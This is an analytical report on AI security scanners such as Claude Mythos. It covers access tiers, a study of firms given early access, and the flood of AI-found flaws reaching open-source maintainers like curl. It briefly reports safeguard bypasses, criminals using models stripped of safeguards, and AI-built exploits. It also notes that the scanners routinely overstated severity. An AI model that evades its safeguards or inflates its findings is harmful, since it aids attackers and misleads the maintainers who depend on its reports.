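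Any Google Cloud customer can use CodeMender with public models. In its July preview, it supported eight major language groups, including C, Java, Python and JavaScript, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Makes CodeMender Available as Managed AI Security Agent*. These groups cover most of the code a SaaS vendor writes, but they did not include the specialised languages used to program factory controllers.

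Open-weight models need no approval either, and an organisation can run them without sending its code to an outside AI company. Woodward and Rogoyski describe a July 2026 assessment by AISI and its American counterpart of Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Researchers gave it 41 recent flaws in V8, the engine that runs JavaScript in Chrome. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, while the best closed models achieved it for about 20 of the 41 flaws on average. On The Last Ones, AISI's 32-step test on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average and completed all the steps in one of ten attempts.

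These tests measured attacking, so they only indirectly show how well the model would repair a council's website. Kimi K3 is also hard to run. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up the model, and would need about 1.4 terabytes of memory even if each took up only half a byte. Few small organisations own such a machine, and those that rent one need somebody to set it up and secure it. Flynn says that teams using smaller open-weight models may have to build their own tools from scratch. Google sells the alternative, but Flynn is right that these teams face extra work.

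#### When scanning becomes cheap

Anthropic set the price of Mythos Preview at $25 per million tokens read and $125 per million written, for use beyond the free credits. A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word. A scan that read 20 million tokens, because the model went over the same code several times, and wrote one million would cost 20 × $25 + $125 = $625. That might be a lot for a volunteer, but it is not much for a company with 60 employees.

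Smaller models are making such work cheaper. SC Media reports that Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber scored 86.2% on CyberGym, a test of spotting flaws in C and C++ code, ahead of Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Google says the model costs a fraction as much to run as traditional frontier models. The result suggests that a defender need not always pay for the largest model, although one benchmark doesn't show that the smaller one is better at everything.

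Lower prices do little about the other barriers and can make the staffing problem worse. If the $625 scan produces 40 findings and each takes an hour to check, someone has to spend a full working week checking them before anyone starts repairs. Making the scan free wouldn't shorten that week. If the company then scanned every month instead of once a year, the checking would take twelve weeks a year, minus any time saved on repeated findings.

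### Three applications

The two volunteers who maintain the unpacking library can each apply to Anthropic for Defense Access from a personal paid plan. They have to apply separately because an approval covers one person. Each needs a government photo ID and perhaps a selfie, and can expect an answer in about two days. On the cheapest plan, Mythos models are available only with extra usage credits. For Daybreak Blue, each volunteer would also need a physical security key.

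So eligibility is not much of an obstacle, and grants or free scanning may cover the cost. Investigating a serious report could still be difficult. Defense Access covers checking whether a flaw is real, but exploit development requires Red Team Access, which individuals can't get. A volunteer who has made the library crash may find that the model refuses to help show whether an attacker could do worse. It is usually safest to fix the bug anyway, which the volunteer has the authority to do, but the main problem is finding the spare time.

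The company that processes expense claims, with 60 employees and three engineers who share the security work, can get Defense Access fairly easily by giving Anthropic its registration details and describing the work. Checking its own product counts as internal use. On a Team plan, however, the access applies to every user, including the sales staff. If the product uses Claude to read receipts, the company also needs separate approval to serve customers from that same Team organisation. It would do better to use a developer account with separate workspaces for security and customer traffic.

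The company's nightly scan will need a new way to log in before 15 December, which should be a small job for engineers who already run everything in the cloud. The company probably can't get Red Team Access, because it has no testing team to name. Its outside penetration testers can apply, but they need a second approval to use the model for clients. The company can repair its own code the same day. If the flaw is in the unpacking library, the company can write a temporary patch but still depends on the maintainers for a lasting fix.

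A county water utility with two IT staff and pump control software bought from a supplier would find getting approval the easiest part. Anthropic's Defense Access is open to infrastructure operators, and OpenAI gives water systems priority for subsidised access. OpenAI has also announced a free licence and half-price usage for local governments. However, OpenAI's *Apply for Daybreak access credits* states that expressing interest does not guarantee funding, model access or a timeline.

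The difficulties begin after approval, when one of the two staff members has to set up the login controls, learn the tool and review its results on top of their other work. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) says that access is only useful with training and support, and it announced a pilot that provides both to a first group of public-sector and water system staff. Without such help, the utility might get approval and never use the tool.

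The utility also has no source code for the pump controls. The model can review network settings and remote-access rules, help interpret alerts and draft questions for the supplier, but it can't produce a patch the utility can install. If the model finds that the controllers accept commands from any computer on the office network, the utility can separate the two networks, which may be more useful than a long list of flaws in another company's software. The utility might use a vetted provider for deeper testing.

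### Access that a government can withdraw

Even an approved organisation can lose access suddenly. On 12 June 2026, the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to obtain a licence before providing its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person, including foreign nationals living in the United States. Anthropic couldn't quickly sort its users by nationality, so it disabled the models for everyone. Reports suggest that a way around the models' safeguards prompted the order, as Woodward and Rogoyski recount.

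A second letter, on 26 June, exempted some trusted partners and Anthropic's foreign staff from the licence requirement for Mythos. International access to the more widely used Fable returned on 1 July, 19 days after the first order, with tighter safeguards. Customers had received no warning, and their contracts usually gave them no remedy.

Woodward and Rogoyski argue that frontier AI is becoming part of national cyber defence, and that countries without their own developers now depend on AI that another state can switch off. They don't think most countries can solve this by training their own frontier models. The cost of the largest models grows by a factor of 2 to 3.5 each year, and two countries control about 90% of the computing power. They instead recommend a mix of measures, including negotiated guarantees of access, open-weight models as a fallback, pooled regional capacity and continued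 spending on basic security.

Their comparison with satellite navigation is good. Europe built its own system, Galileo, although the United States was an ally, because an ally could still deny access to GPS in a crisis. But a national frontier model is harder to justify, because it may be out of date in months, while a navigation system can be useful for decades. Open-weight models are an imperfect fallback, since China could restrict future releases.

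The risk to an organisation from losing access to an AI model depends on what work would stop without it. Woodward and Rogoyski think this risk lies mostly in the future, since most intrusions still exploit basic failings. A council that waits 45 days for its supplier would be little affected by losing an AI scanner for 19 days. A SaaS vendor that can't release updates until the model has checked them would have a serious problem, because its fixes would be delayed too. It should keep a second tool ready and authorise a named person to release updates without a check by either tool.

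### Whether companies should restrict release

The main argument for restricting a model like Mythos is that it gives defenders a head start. Partners can find and fix flaws before criminals have an equally powerful tool, and a fix in a widely used product also protects people without access to the model. Anthropic said in June that, to its knowledge, no AI developer had yet built safeguards strong enough for general release. If that was right, an early release would have given attackers the model at the same time as defenders, some of whom need a supplier's permission or a maintenance window before they can fix flaws.

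The restriction may have given defenders a head start of only about three months against attacks on weakly defended networks, and a longer one against attacks that need a difficult new exploit. In June, Anthropic expected many other companies to have models of this class within 6 to 12 months. On one measure, the open-weight model Kimi K3 got close sooner. It had finished The Last Ones by late July, though less reliably than Mythos Preview, which first did so in April. On difficult exploits, Kimi K3 was still far behind the best closed models.

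If a partner found the flaw early, three months would be long enough for the council in the earlier example, which needed 59 days to install a fix. It would be too short for the plant, which needed 120 days, and it would not help with a system that is out of support.

Critics object that restricting access leaves excluded organisations facing the danger without the tool, as HaystackID wrote of Glasswing in a newsletter. Choosing partners by the number of people an attack could harm made this worse for small organisations. Safeguards also hinder defenders more than attackers, because a volunteer trying to confirm a flaw has to stop when the model refuses, while a criminal can switch to an open-weight model with its safeguards removed. A few companies, in some cases together with the US government, decide who counts as a defender.

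OpenAI bases access on who the user is and what they are doing, as well as on restrictions that apply to everyone, according to SecurityBrief US. In August OpenAI called wide access for defenders crucial, but accepted that models with fewer safeguards carry extra risks from misuse and from the models' own behaviour. Approving many more people also creates more accounts that criminals might steal. That is a good reason for the rules about hardware keys, even though they are a nuisance for the small teams that wider access is meant to help.

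The case for restricting AI help is much stronger for building exploits than for finding and patching flaws. A council would rarely need a model to write an attack, but it could lose a lot if it couldn't get help reading its own logs. By December 2026 all three companies offered ordinary customers help with finding and patching flaws, while limiting exploit development to approved organisations. This division is reasonable, but it disadvantages volunteer maintainers, who sometimes need a working exploit to convince others that a flaw is serious and can't apply for the tier that would let them make one.

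## What early access did for the firms inside and outside it

A council without access to a frontier model still runs software from companies that have it. The council benefits if those companies fix flaws before criminals find them, but loses if the fixes show attackers where to look or arrive faster than its staff can install them. Two researchers predicted in 2025 that organisations like this would fare badly. Project Glasswing gave some large companies Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview months before most others, so part of that prediction can now be checked.

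### Why slow organisations might lose

*Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) divides organisations by whether they take the risk of attack seriously and can change their defences quickly. Google and similar "leading-edge" companies do both. "Trailing-edge" organisations run old software, have few security staff and struggle to install patches promptly. They are common. In a British government survey the paper cites, only 32% of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks.

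*The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (Lohn, 2025) collected nine arguments that AI helps attackers more and nine that it helps defenders more, and found the field too varied for a single answer. Murphy and Stone think the answer hardly matters to a trailing-edge organisation. A program contains a limited number of flaws, so a defender who searches hard enough can plausibly find nearly all of them, and AI may help Google do so. An organisation that barely searches gets no such benefit and faces better-equipped attackers.

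Such organisations have mostly escaped so far because attacking them took too much skilled work. Suppose breaking into a small council costs a criminal $5,000 in labour and brings in $2,000 on average. The criminal will leave it alone, however weak its defences. If AI cuts the cost to $500, the attack becomes profitable. Murphy and Stone also expect AI to let less skilled people attack, and to remove the habits and reused code that help investigators identify culprits, so that fewer criminals fear arrest.

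They also expect attacks to come sooner. AI can turn advisories and patches into exploits, look for similar flaws near one that has been fixed, and identify organisations running the affected software. One of the two used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a weak model by 2026 standards, to exploit several serious flaws within hours. It worked from the public descriptions and the projects' change histories.

Defensive AI spreads more slowly, because each organisation has to fit it to its own network and organisational problems often get in the way. Equifax, an American credit reporting agency, learned in March 2017 of a flaw in Apache Struts, an open-source tool for building web applications. Its staff patched most systems within days but missed one old application. Attackers got in through that application in May and took records on about 148 million Americans before Equifax noticed in late July. Auditors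 had told the company years earlier to automate its patching and keep an accurate list of its software, but it had done neither.

The prediction depends on four claims that evidence could support or undermine:

- Criminals take up AI quickly.
- Published flaws and fixes lead to more attacks than they used to.
- Trailing-edge organisations go on installing fixes slowly.
- Better software from leading companies doesn't make up for all this. Murphy and Stone accept that everyone who uses the software benefits once the patches roll out, but they don't expect this to change the overall picture.

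Criminals have used AI to exploit a flaw in at least one clear case, though a single case doesn't show how often this happens. According to The Next Web, Google's threat researchers described in May 2026 a criminal who used a frontier model to find a way around two-factor authentication, build an exploit and use it before any defender knew of the flaw.

### Comparing firms with and without the model

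Mosk (2026), in *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?*, studied 13 firms that had early access to Mythos Preview: the eleven launch partners, Anthropic itself, and IBM, which joined in May. Mosk compared their disclosures before and after April with those of firms that could not have had the model, because AI tools were improving for everyone and disclosures might have risen even without early access. The main comparison group is 267 Chinese firms, since Anthropic bars companies under Chinese control from all its models.

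The method, called difference-in-differences, compares growth rates. If firms with access went from 10 published flaws a month to 24, while firms without it went from 10 to 12, the first group's count rose 2.4-fold and the second's 1.2-fold, so the estimated effect of access is a doubling. The estimate is correct only if both groups' counts would otherwise have grown at the same rate. Nobody can observe that directly, but Mosk found no significant difference between the groups in the months before early access began, and no effect in a test that set the launch date a year earlier.

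From October 2025 to September 2026, disclosures by firms with access rose by about 120% relative to the Chinese firms, or roughly 36 extra flaws per firm each month on top of an earlier average of 29. The estimate is very uncertain because it covers only 13 firms, and one cautious test gives a range of 1.4 to 3.4 times for the increase. The main estimate also weights every firm equally, so CrowdStrike, which publishes almost no flaws, counts as much as Microsoft. Giving more weight to the firms with the most flaws produces roughly a threefold rise, which is closer to what customers of the largest firms experienced.

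High-impact flaws rose most, to about two and a half times their earlier level relative to the Chinese firms. The median time between reserving an identifier for a flaw and publishing it fell from 75 days to 22, so the firms were not just publishing a backlog of old reports.

As a check, Mosk compared the 13 firms with 26 large non-Chinese ones, including Oracle, Intel and several banks. This comparison stops in May because Glasswing expanded in June and some of the 26 may have joined. It shows a much smaller rise of about 40%, and whether that is statistically distinguishable from zero depends on the test. Part of the reason for the smaller rise is that the comparison stops early, since the comparison with Chinese firms also shows smaller effects in the first two months. Another is that at least one of the 26, Cloudflare, probably had access. Anthropic reported in May that Cloudflare, which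 runs security and delivery services for websites, had already found 2,000 bugs in its own systems as part of Glasswing. Including firms with access in the comparison group tends to make the effect of access look too small.

#### The model, or the money that came with it

Some of the rise began before Mythos. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 to ordinary customers in February, and Chinese firms could not use that model either. When Mosk allows for a separate jump in February, the estimated effect of Mythos falls from 120% to about 63%. The split is rough because the calculation counts March as part of the earlier jump, although partners were already trying Mythos that month.

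The partners also received free usage credits, so they may have found more flaws partly because they searched more. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) makes this point and cites curl, a widely used and heavily audited data-transfer tool, as a counterexample to the idea that only Mythos could have found so many flaws. Several AI scanners had reportedly checked curl's code already, and Mythos found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concludes that Mythos was clearly better at building exploits, but that nobody knows how much better it was at finding flaws on a fixed budget.

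This is fairly good news for organisations without early access. If money and attention produced much of the gain, a small vendor with a public model and funding for a week of scanning could get some of it too.

### Fixing kept pace, at least for published flaws

Firms with early access became no slower at fixing flaws compared with other vendors. Mosk checked this because finding more flaws would help little if repairs took proportionally longer. The analysis used the report and fix dates for 658 flaws from the Zero Day Initiative, a programme that buys flaws from researchers and passes them to vendors. The data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. Linux distributions, which repackage fixes for their users, did not slow down measurably either. Their median time to ship a fix for those firms' flaws stayed at one day, although their security teams did not have the model.

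Both measures leave out unpublished flaws. Anthropic reported that its partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws within a month, most of them still undisclosed. Mosk's main estimate implies only about 470 extra disclosures a month from all 13 firms. A backlog of unpublished flaws could therefore be growing inside the companies while published ones seem to be handled as quickly as before. Customers can't install fixes for the flaws in that backlog, and someone else, possibly a criminal, may find them before fixes are released.

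### What outside researchers did

Large companies run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for reporting flaws. Once a company's own staff can search with a frontier model, an outsider is less likely to find a flaw first. Mosk followed 7,237 people and teams who had received credit for at least one flaw in 2024 and did not work for the 13 firms. Those who had worked only on those firms' code reported 57% fewer flaws there after the launch than researchers with no such history. They reported about two and a half times as many in the code of other non-Chinese vendors, and were just as likely to remain active.

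This could help organisations whose software gets little attention, but the number of extra flaws found would be small. Only 981 of these researchers had done more than half their work on the 13 firms' code. Before the launch, they each averaged about one flaw in other vendors' code every four years. If all 981 had increased that rate by the estimated amount, they would have added fewer than 30 flaws a month to the more than 3,300 that the other non-Chinese vendors were already publishing. The data also don't show that researchers moved to neglected code, because "other vendors" includes Oracle and Adobe as well as the company that sells the council its planning system.

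The 57% may also include a decline that had begun before the launch. External reports to the 13 firms still roughly tripled, mostly because of people who had received no credit in 2024. Established specialists moved some of their work elsewhere while newcomers arrived in larger numbers, so this was not simply a fixed supply of researchers moving from Microsoft and Google to other organisations.

### A smaller share of flaws attacked, but not fewer

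Before the launch, attackers exploited 1.4% of the 13 firms' flaws within a month of publication. Relative to Chinese firms, this share fell by 0.9 percentage points, or about two thirds. It would be easy to read this as a large fall in attacks, but the number of exploited flaws did not measurably change. Suppose a company publishes 100 flaws a month and attackers use two of them. Then it gets a better tool and publishes 200:

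| | Before | Attackers ignore the extra flaws | Attackers use them at the old rate | The company also finds one flaw before attackers do |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws published | 100 | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Flaws attacked | 2 | 2 | 4 | 1 |
| Share attacked | 2% | 1% | 2% | 0.5% |

If attackers ignore the extra flaws, the share halves but customers face the same two attacks. Mosk's results look most like this case. Both before and after the launch, the 13 firms together published about 6.5 flaws a month that attackers exploited within three months. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) fits this pattern, reporting known attacks for only two of the 442 CVE records it credits to Anthropic. The two sources are not fully independent, because Mosk relies partly on VulnCheck's data.

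Most of the fall in the share came from zero-days. Companies often learn of a zero-day because somebody spots an attack, whereas flaws found by scanning have usually not been used in one. Adding hundreds of scanned flaws therefore lowers the zero-day share even if attackers carry on as before. If the firms were finding their flaws before attackers did, the number of zero-days would eventually fall. It had not fallen by the autumn, but attackers had probably prepared most of that period's zero-days before the launch, and at about four a month even a large drop would be hard to detect.

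The estimates are also weak. The fall of 0.9 points is only just statistically significant, and the fall against Chinese firms is not significant over three months. Against the large non-Chinese firms, the fall is significant over three months but not over one. Mosk calls the decline "suggestive rather than established". The finding that the number of attacked flaws did not change is also uncertain, because the three-month estimate is compatible with anything from a fall of two thirds to a rise of about 40%.

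For a council that takes 59 days to install a fix, the most important figure is the number of flaws that attackers begin to use *after* publication. Mosk's estimate of the change in that number is compatible with anything from a fall of more than three quarters to almost a tripling, so the study offers little evidence on whether the extra disclosures increased the risk to organisations that are slow to install fixes.

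They should also worry about the number of their flaws with public exploit code, which rose by about two thirds relative to the large non-Chinese firms, roughly in line with disclosures. Attackers don't seem to have used the extra code. Mosk suggests that attackers have limited capacity and choose the most rewarding flaws, but Murphy and Stone expect AI to remove that limit.

### How this reaches a council, a factory or a small vendor

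Safer shared software is probably the largest benefit. The council's laptops run Windows and its staff use Chrome, so each flaw that Microsoft or Google fixes is one fewer for attackers to find. The council needs neither access nor expertise to benefit, but until it installs the update that fixes a flaw, it may be worse off than if nobody had found that flaw.

Organisations certainly have more fixes to install. Epoch AI (2026) counted about 2,500 serious flaws published by 21 large software organisations in July 2026, around five times the highest monthly total before Mythos. The number of updates need not have risen as much, because Microsoft and Google account for about two thirds of the 13 firms' disclosures from June to September in Mosk's data, and Microsoft bundles its fixes into a monthly release. A bundle of 500 fixes takes the council's staff no longer than a bundle of 100 if their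 laptops update themselves. But engineers have to test each change to a factory workstation before the next planned stop, so a larger bundle can mean more testing, and skipping it leaves more known flaws open.

Meanwhile the council's planning system may have improved very little. Its supplier was not a Glasswing partner, and the gap is likely to be widest in the supplier's own code. Access has since widened, so the supplier could probably now get a Mythos model if it applied, but it would start months behind. Attackers who find Windows harder to break also have a reason to try the planning system instead, though nobody has yet measured whether they do.

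The same gap can open between countries. *Artificial Intelligence as Game Changer in Cybersecurity* (2026), a June paper on Africa, points out that no African organisation was in the programme. It argues that restricted access protects outsiders only while the capability stays rare, and that attackers will benefit first when it spreads because they don't have to wait for approval. Woodward and Rogoyski likewise apply Murphy and Stone's description of trailing-edge organisations to whole states.

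A SaaS vendor such as the expense-claims company may be better off overall, because it runs on shared components that large firms have been repairing and it can install fixes within a day. It still has to secure its own code.

### What the study can't see

Mosk observes when a vendor releases a fix, but not whether anyone installs it. The claim that trailing-edge organisations will stay slow to install fixes therefore remains untested, and most of Murphy and Stone's argument depends on it. Researchers could test the claim with records of when councils and factories installed each update, but public vulnerability databases don't contain them.

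The study also counts exploited flaws rather than victims. In 2017 the WannaCry worm used a Windows flaw to infect hundreds of thousands of computers, two months after Microsoft had released the fix. That flaw would add one to a count like Mosk's, as would a flaw that spies used against a single embassy. Murphy and Stone most fear that AI will make attacks cheap enough for criminals to use each flaw against many more councils, but even a tenfold increase in the number of councils attacked would not change the count.

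Three months is also a short follow-up period. The factory in the earlier example takes 120 days to install a fix, so an attack in its last month of exposure would fall outside Mosk's longest window. The study also covers a period in which attackers had no access to Mythos itself, so it measures the effect of a head start and provides little evidence of what happens once criminals can run a similar model without restrictions.

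#### Chinese firms as stand-ins

The Chinese firms are useful for measuring what Mythos added because none of them could get it, but they don't closely resemble a council or a small vendor. Huawei and Lenovo are large technology companies with access to capable Chinese AI models. Two router makers, Tenda and TOTOLINK, published more of the group's flaws than any other firm. China also requires vendors to report flaws to a ministry within two days and restricts what they may share abroad. Mosk found no sign that disclosure practice changed around the launch, but could not rule out that the authorities were keeping some flaws out of public databases.

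Evidence of attacks on Chinese products also takes longer to appear. The first evidence came a median of 175 days after publication for the Chinese firms' exploited flaws, compared with the same day for the 13 firms'. Only eight Chinese flaws in the study period had a known attack within three months, too few for a precise comparison.

A small SaaS vendor might not appear in this kind of data at all, because a company that repairs a service on its own servers has nothing for customers to install and often publishes no CVE record. Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious, but in Mosk's data it published no flaws in April or May and about one a month over the summer. Mosk's figures would look the same whether the expense-claims company doubled its security or neglected it completely. A council that only buys software has no flaws of its own to publish, so its closest comparison would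 be another council with the same systems and a faster supplier.

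## How open-source maintainers can handle more reports than they can fix

Organisations that depend on an open-source library can't install a fix until its maintainers release it, so a backlog at one popular library can leave thousands of them waiting. Finding flaws used to be the slow part, but AI models now find them faster than people can check and repair them. Volunteers do much of this work.

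### Where Anthropic's findings pile up

The most detailed public record of this comes from Anthropic, which uses its Claude models to search open-source software. A model first produces a candidate, meaning a crash or suspected flaw that nobody has checked. One of six outside security firms may then reproduce it, judge how serious it is and write a report for the maintainers. Anthropic also sends some findings without this review, in some cases because the maintainers asked for them. In its disclosure dashboard of 2 November, Anthropic (2026) gave these counts:

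| Stage | Findings | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 37,966 | |
| Reviewed by an outside firm | 6,376 | 16.8% of candidates |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 | 94.2% of those reviewed |
| Reported after review | 1,862 | 31.0% of those confirmed |
| Reported without outside review | 3,225 | 8.5% of candidates |
| Reported in total, to 680 projects | 5,087 | 13.4% of candidates |
| Acknowledged by a maintainer | 3,635 | 71.5% of those reported |
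| Patched | 629 | 12.4% of those reported |

The 94.2% is the share of reviewed findings that the firms judged to be real. It includes duplicates and bugs that the maintainers will probably never fix. Anthropic also prioritizes serious findings, so the 31,590 candidates that no firm has reviewed may well be of lower quality.

Of the 5,087 reports, 629 (12.4%) have led to a patch. Those patches cover 1.7% of all the candidates, a figure that describes the whole programme but is a poor measure of how maintainers are coping, because Anthropic hasn't yet told them about roughly six in seven of the candidates.

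Part of the backlog forms before findings reach maintainers. The firms have confirmed 4,147 more findings than Anthropic has reported after review. Some of these are duplicates, but Anthropic says it has lacked the capacity to report many others.

Repairs are slower still. According to Help Net Security's *Most of the bugs Claude Mythos found have never been checked by a human*, the firms had reviewed 1,900 candidates by 22 May, and maintainers had received 1,596 reports and patched 97 flaws. Over the next 164 days, the firms reviewed another 4,476 candidates, while maintainers received 3,491 more reports and patched 532 more flaws, or between six and seven new reports for every patch. At that pace, the 4,458 reports with no known patch would take nearly four years to clear, even if no more arrived. Hiring more reviewers would mostly move the backlog from Anthropic to the maintainers.

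This comparison is rough. The May figures cover Mythos Preview's findings, while the November ones include other Claude models' findings too. Many reports were also recent in November, and some will never need a patch. Anthropic probably misses some patches as well, because projects don't always publish an advisory and it then has to scan for the patch itself, according to SecurityWeek's report on the May figures. A fairer measure would count how many of the reports sent in one month had a patch 90 days later.

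The load is also uneven. Projects receive seven or eight reports on average, but the dashboard's public list has 13 CVE records for wolfSSL, an encryption library, and 12 for FreeRDP, a remote desktop program. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down because they needed more time to respond, according to eWeek's *Anthropic’s Claude Mythos Flags 23K Potential Open-Source Security Flaws*.

### Why VulnCheck counts only 217 fixes

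VulnCheck, which sells data on vulnerabilities, put the number of fixes at 217 on 9 November, about a third of Anthropic's figure. The figures differ because VulnCheck counted the entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger of individual findings, while Anthropic's dashboard counts every reported flaw that the company knows has a patch.

The ledger probably lags behind the dashboard because it reveals a finding's details only when the disclosure window closes, which can be well after the patch. Careless record-keeping may also explain some of the gap. Two months earlier, Patrick Garrity, who tracks the programme for VulnCheck, found 202 fixes in the ledger when the dashboard gave 421, and suspected that Anthropic hadn't reviewed the ledger carefully (Garrity, 2026, *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*).

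VulnCheck's main criticism is that Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings in two months but only 15 fixes. The dashboard shows 208 new patches in that time, which is still fewer than two for every hundred new findings. VulnCheck is right that repairs are falling behind, but it overstates how badly.

Anthropic's running total of reported findings fell between 2 October and 2 November. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that the company stopped counting many findings that duplicated its other findings, along with some it had withdrawn. The ledger's "duplicate" label means that Anthropic had logged the same flaw twice, but when the number of duplicates jumped from 2 to 1,670, VulnCheck took this as a sign that other people were finding the flaws first while Anthropic delayed reporting them. Garrity's September article offers better evidence for that concern, listing 18 flaws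 that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them.

Removing duplicate reports makes the dashboard more accurate, but maintainers have still spent time on them. It also reduces the denominator, so the 12.4% looks slightly better than the rate across all the reports maintainers had to read.

### How curl went from invented reports to real ones

Daniel Stenberg, who founded and still leads development of the data-transfer tool curl, has described in unusual detail what the work is like for the people who receive the reports, which the dashboard can't show. curl has more than twenty billion installations, including in phones, cars and televisions.

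*From suspicion to published curl CVE* (Stenberg, 2025) reports that curl's security team had seven experienced maintainers in September 2025 and received three or four reports a week. Someone usually replied within an hour. Most reports didn't describe a security problem, and many of the worst came from people who had asked a chatbot to find a flaw and submitted whatever it invented. curl was paying for valid reports at the time, which gave people a reason to try. It stopped paying on 1 February 2026.

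Other projects had similar trouble. In March, Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* (2026) described volunteers whose inboxes were filling with vague reports written by AI agents. But Stenberg recalled in *ignore the slop* (2026) that invented reports had practically disappeared at curl by the spring. Ending the bounty may have helped, though it can't be the whole explanation, since the total number of reports went up. Better models had made it easy to find real mistakes.

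Anthropic's most publicised model contributed little at first. Its first scan of curl, in May, reported five "confirmed" vulnerabilities, but only one minor flaw remained after several hours of checking, as Stenberg recounts in *Mythos finds a curl vulnerability*. Of the other four, three described behaviour that curl's documentation already explained, and one was an ordinary bug. Earlier AI tools, mainly from AISLE, ZeroPath and OpenAI, had led to 200 to 300 bug fixes in curl over the previous eight to ten months, so the easier flaws were already gone.

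By late August, neither Mythos nor OpenAI's Codex Security could find anything more in curl. AISLE then ran its own scanner and sent 29 reports, six of which became CVE records (Fort, 2026, *AISLE Discovered Six curl CVEs After OpenAI and Anthropic Found Zero*). AISLE has an obvious interest in telling this story, but maintainers still shouldn't treat an empty result from one scanner as proof that their code is clean.

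In October the reports became more serious and more numerous. curl published a release a few weeks early to fix a high-severity flaw, only its third since 2021, and 21 less severe ones (Stenberg's *Twenty-two pending curl vulnerabilities* (2026)). Days after that release, reports began arriving at about ten a day. Stenberg's *[Daniel's week] October 24, 2026* (2026) describes spending most of a week sorting, fixing and dismissing them. At that pace curl would receive about 70 reports a week, about twenty times as many as a year earlier.

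Then curl joined OSS Scanner, a free service in which Anthropic's models scan important open-source projects and send the results straight to the maintainers. The first email arrived on 5 November with 45 claimed vulnerabilities. By 9 November, VulnCheck could see 34 of them on curl's public tracker. curl had decided that 19 were not vulnerabilities, accepted six as low-severity vulnerabilities and not yet decided on nine. On 18 November, Stenberg (2026) reported in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that only five of the 45 were vulnerabilities, all of low severity. Another 36 were ordinary bugs, three were not bugs, and following the advice in the last one would have created the flaw it warned about.

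Although 89% of the reports wrongly claimed a vulnerability, 91% described something that needed fixing. Stenberg thinks the reports are high quality but "way too eager" to call bugs vulnerabilities. curl had recently raised its threshold for low severity, so it would have accepted more of them as vulnerabilities a few months earlier.

Anthropic's own test produced a very different result. *Anthropic offers free AI security scans to open-source maintainers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that penetration testers checked 97 findings from an early version of the scanner, and 85 met Anthropic's standard for disclosure. Another 11 were real but duplicated known problems, and one was invalid. All 97 were rated high or critical and came from 48 projects, whereas Anthropic had rated 44 of curl's 45 findings as low. curl is also among the most heavily checked programs in the world. A library that nobody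 has scanned before will probably get more serious findings than curl did and have fewer people to deal with them.

### Why accurate reports can mean more work

An invented report wastes about an hour, but a correct one can take several evenings. Suppose the two volunteers who maintain the unpacking library have ten hours between them each week and receive six reports. Checking a report takes an hour, and fixing a real problem takes four. All these numbers are assumptions.

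| Six reports a week | Hours checking | Hours fixing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| One is real | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Five are real | 6 | 20 | 26 |
| Five are real, and each report has a working test | 2 | 20 | 22 |
| The same, with a patch that halves the repair time | 2 | 10 | 12 |

When only one report in six was real, the volunteers could just keep up. Now five in six are real, and handling all the reports would take 26 hours a week, but the volunteers have only 10. A good test for each report cuts checking time from an hour to 20 minutes, but this saves only four hours a week because most of the work is now repairs. A usable patch for each real report saves another ten hours. Even with both, the volunteers are two hours short every week, so some of the work has to wait.

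Most of the repair work can wait. If only one of the five real problems is a security flaw, the volunteers can check everything and repair that flaw in four hours. That leaves six hours for ordinary bugs, enough to fix three of the four. The backlog still grows, but it consists of bugs that don't put anyone at risk.

### A procedure for a small project

A written procedure lets maintainers reserve their limited time for serious flaws. Much of what follows comes from the curl project, with changes where a two-person project can't do what curl does.

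#### Deciding what counts, and where reports go

The project needs a short security policy, usually a file in its code repository. It should give one private address for reports and list the versions the project still fixes. It should also describe the threat model, which means the attackers the software is supposed to withstand and what they can do. The unpacking library's maintainers might promise that it will survive any compressed file from a stranger, but not a programmer who calls its functions in ways the documentation forbids. Such a threat model would have settled three of the five findings in curl's first Mythos scan without much discussion.

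A threat model also makes scanning cheaper. Before scanning each project, the Apache Software Foundation, which supports many open-source projects, had its security team review the project's threat model. Scans then cost about a fifth less, according to the foundation's *Security scanning at Foundation scale*, and maintainers could discard findings outside the model.

Maintainers can also limit the reports they take in. curl's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy* rules out reports by email because the team loses track of them. curl also limits each contributor to two open proposals for code changes at a time, whether or not they used AI. The volunteers could set a similar limit on minor reports and ask for them one at a time instead of in a bundle of 45. They shouldn't limit reports of serious flaws, since a person's sixth report may be the one that matters.

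#### Asking for a test and a patch

Each report should begin with a few sentences in the reporter's own words, followed by a test that triggers the problem and, if possible, a patch. AI tools now produce good tests easily, so this is fair to ask. Anton Arapov of the OpenSSL Corporation told Help Net Security that a report with a real exploit is "basically job done for an engineer", because the engineer can verify it immediately. An exploit helps less with repairing the problem, however. A volunteer-run project can't demand a full exploit from everyone, because some AI models refuse to write one. For the unpacking library, a compressed file that causes a crash is enough.

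Someone still has to review the patches. A few that curl received from OSS Scanner were almost exactly right, but more often a maintainer had to work through a long report and write the fix. Stenberg also noticed that once curl publishes a fix, researchers use AI to look for similar mistakes nearby or for gaps in the fix itself. The volunteers should do this search before the release, so they can fix related flaws before a researcher reports them or an attacker finds them.

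#### Working in order of severity

Maintainers should rate each flaw themselves, because the reporter's rating is often too high. Garrity examined the Anthropic findings that both Claude and the maintainers had rated. Claude rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers rated 51.3% that way.

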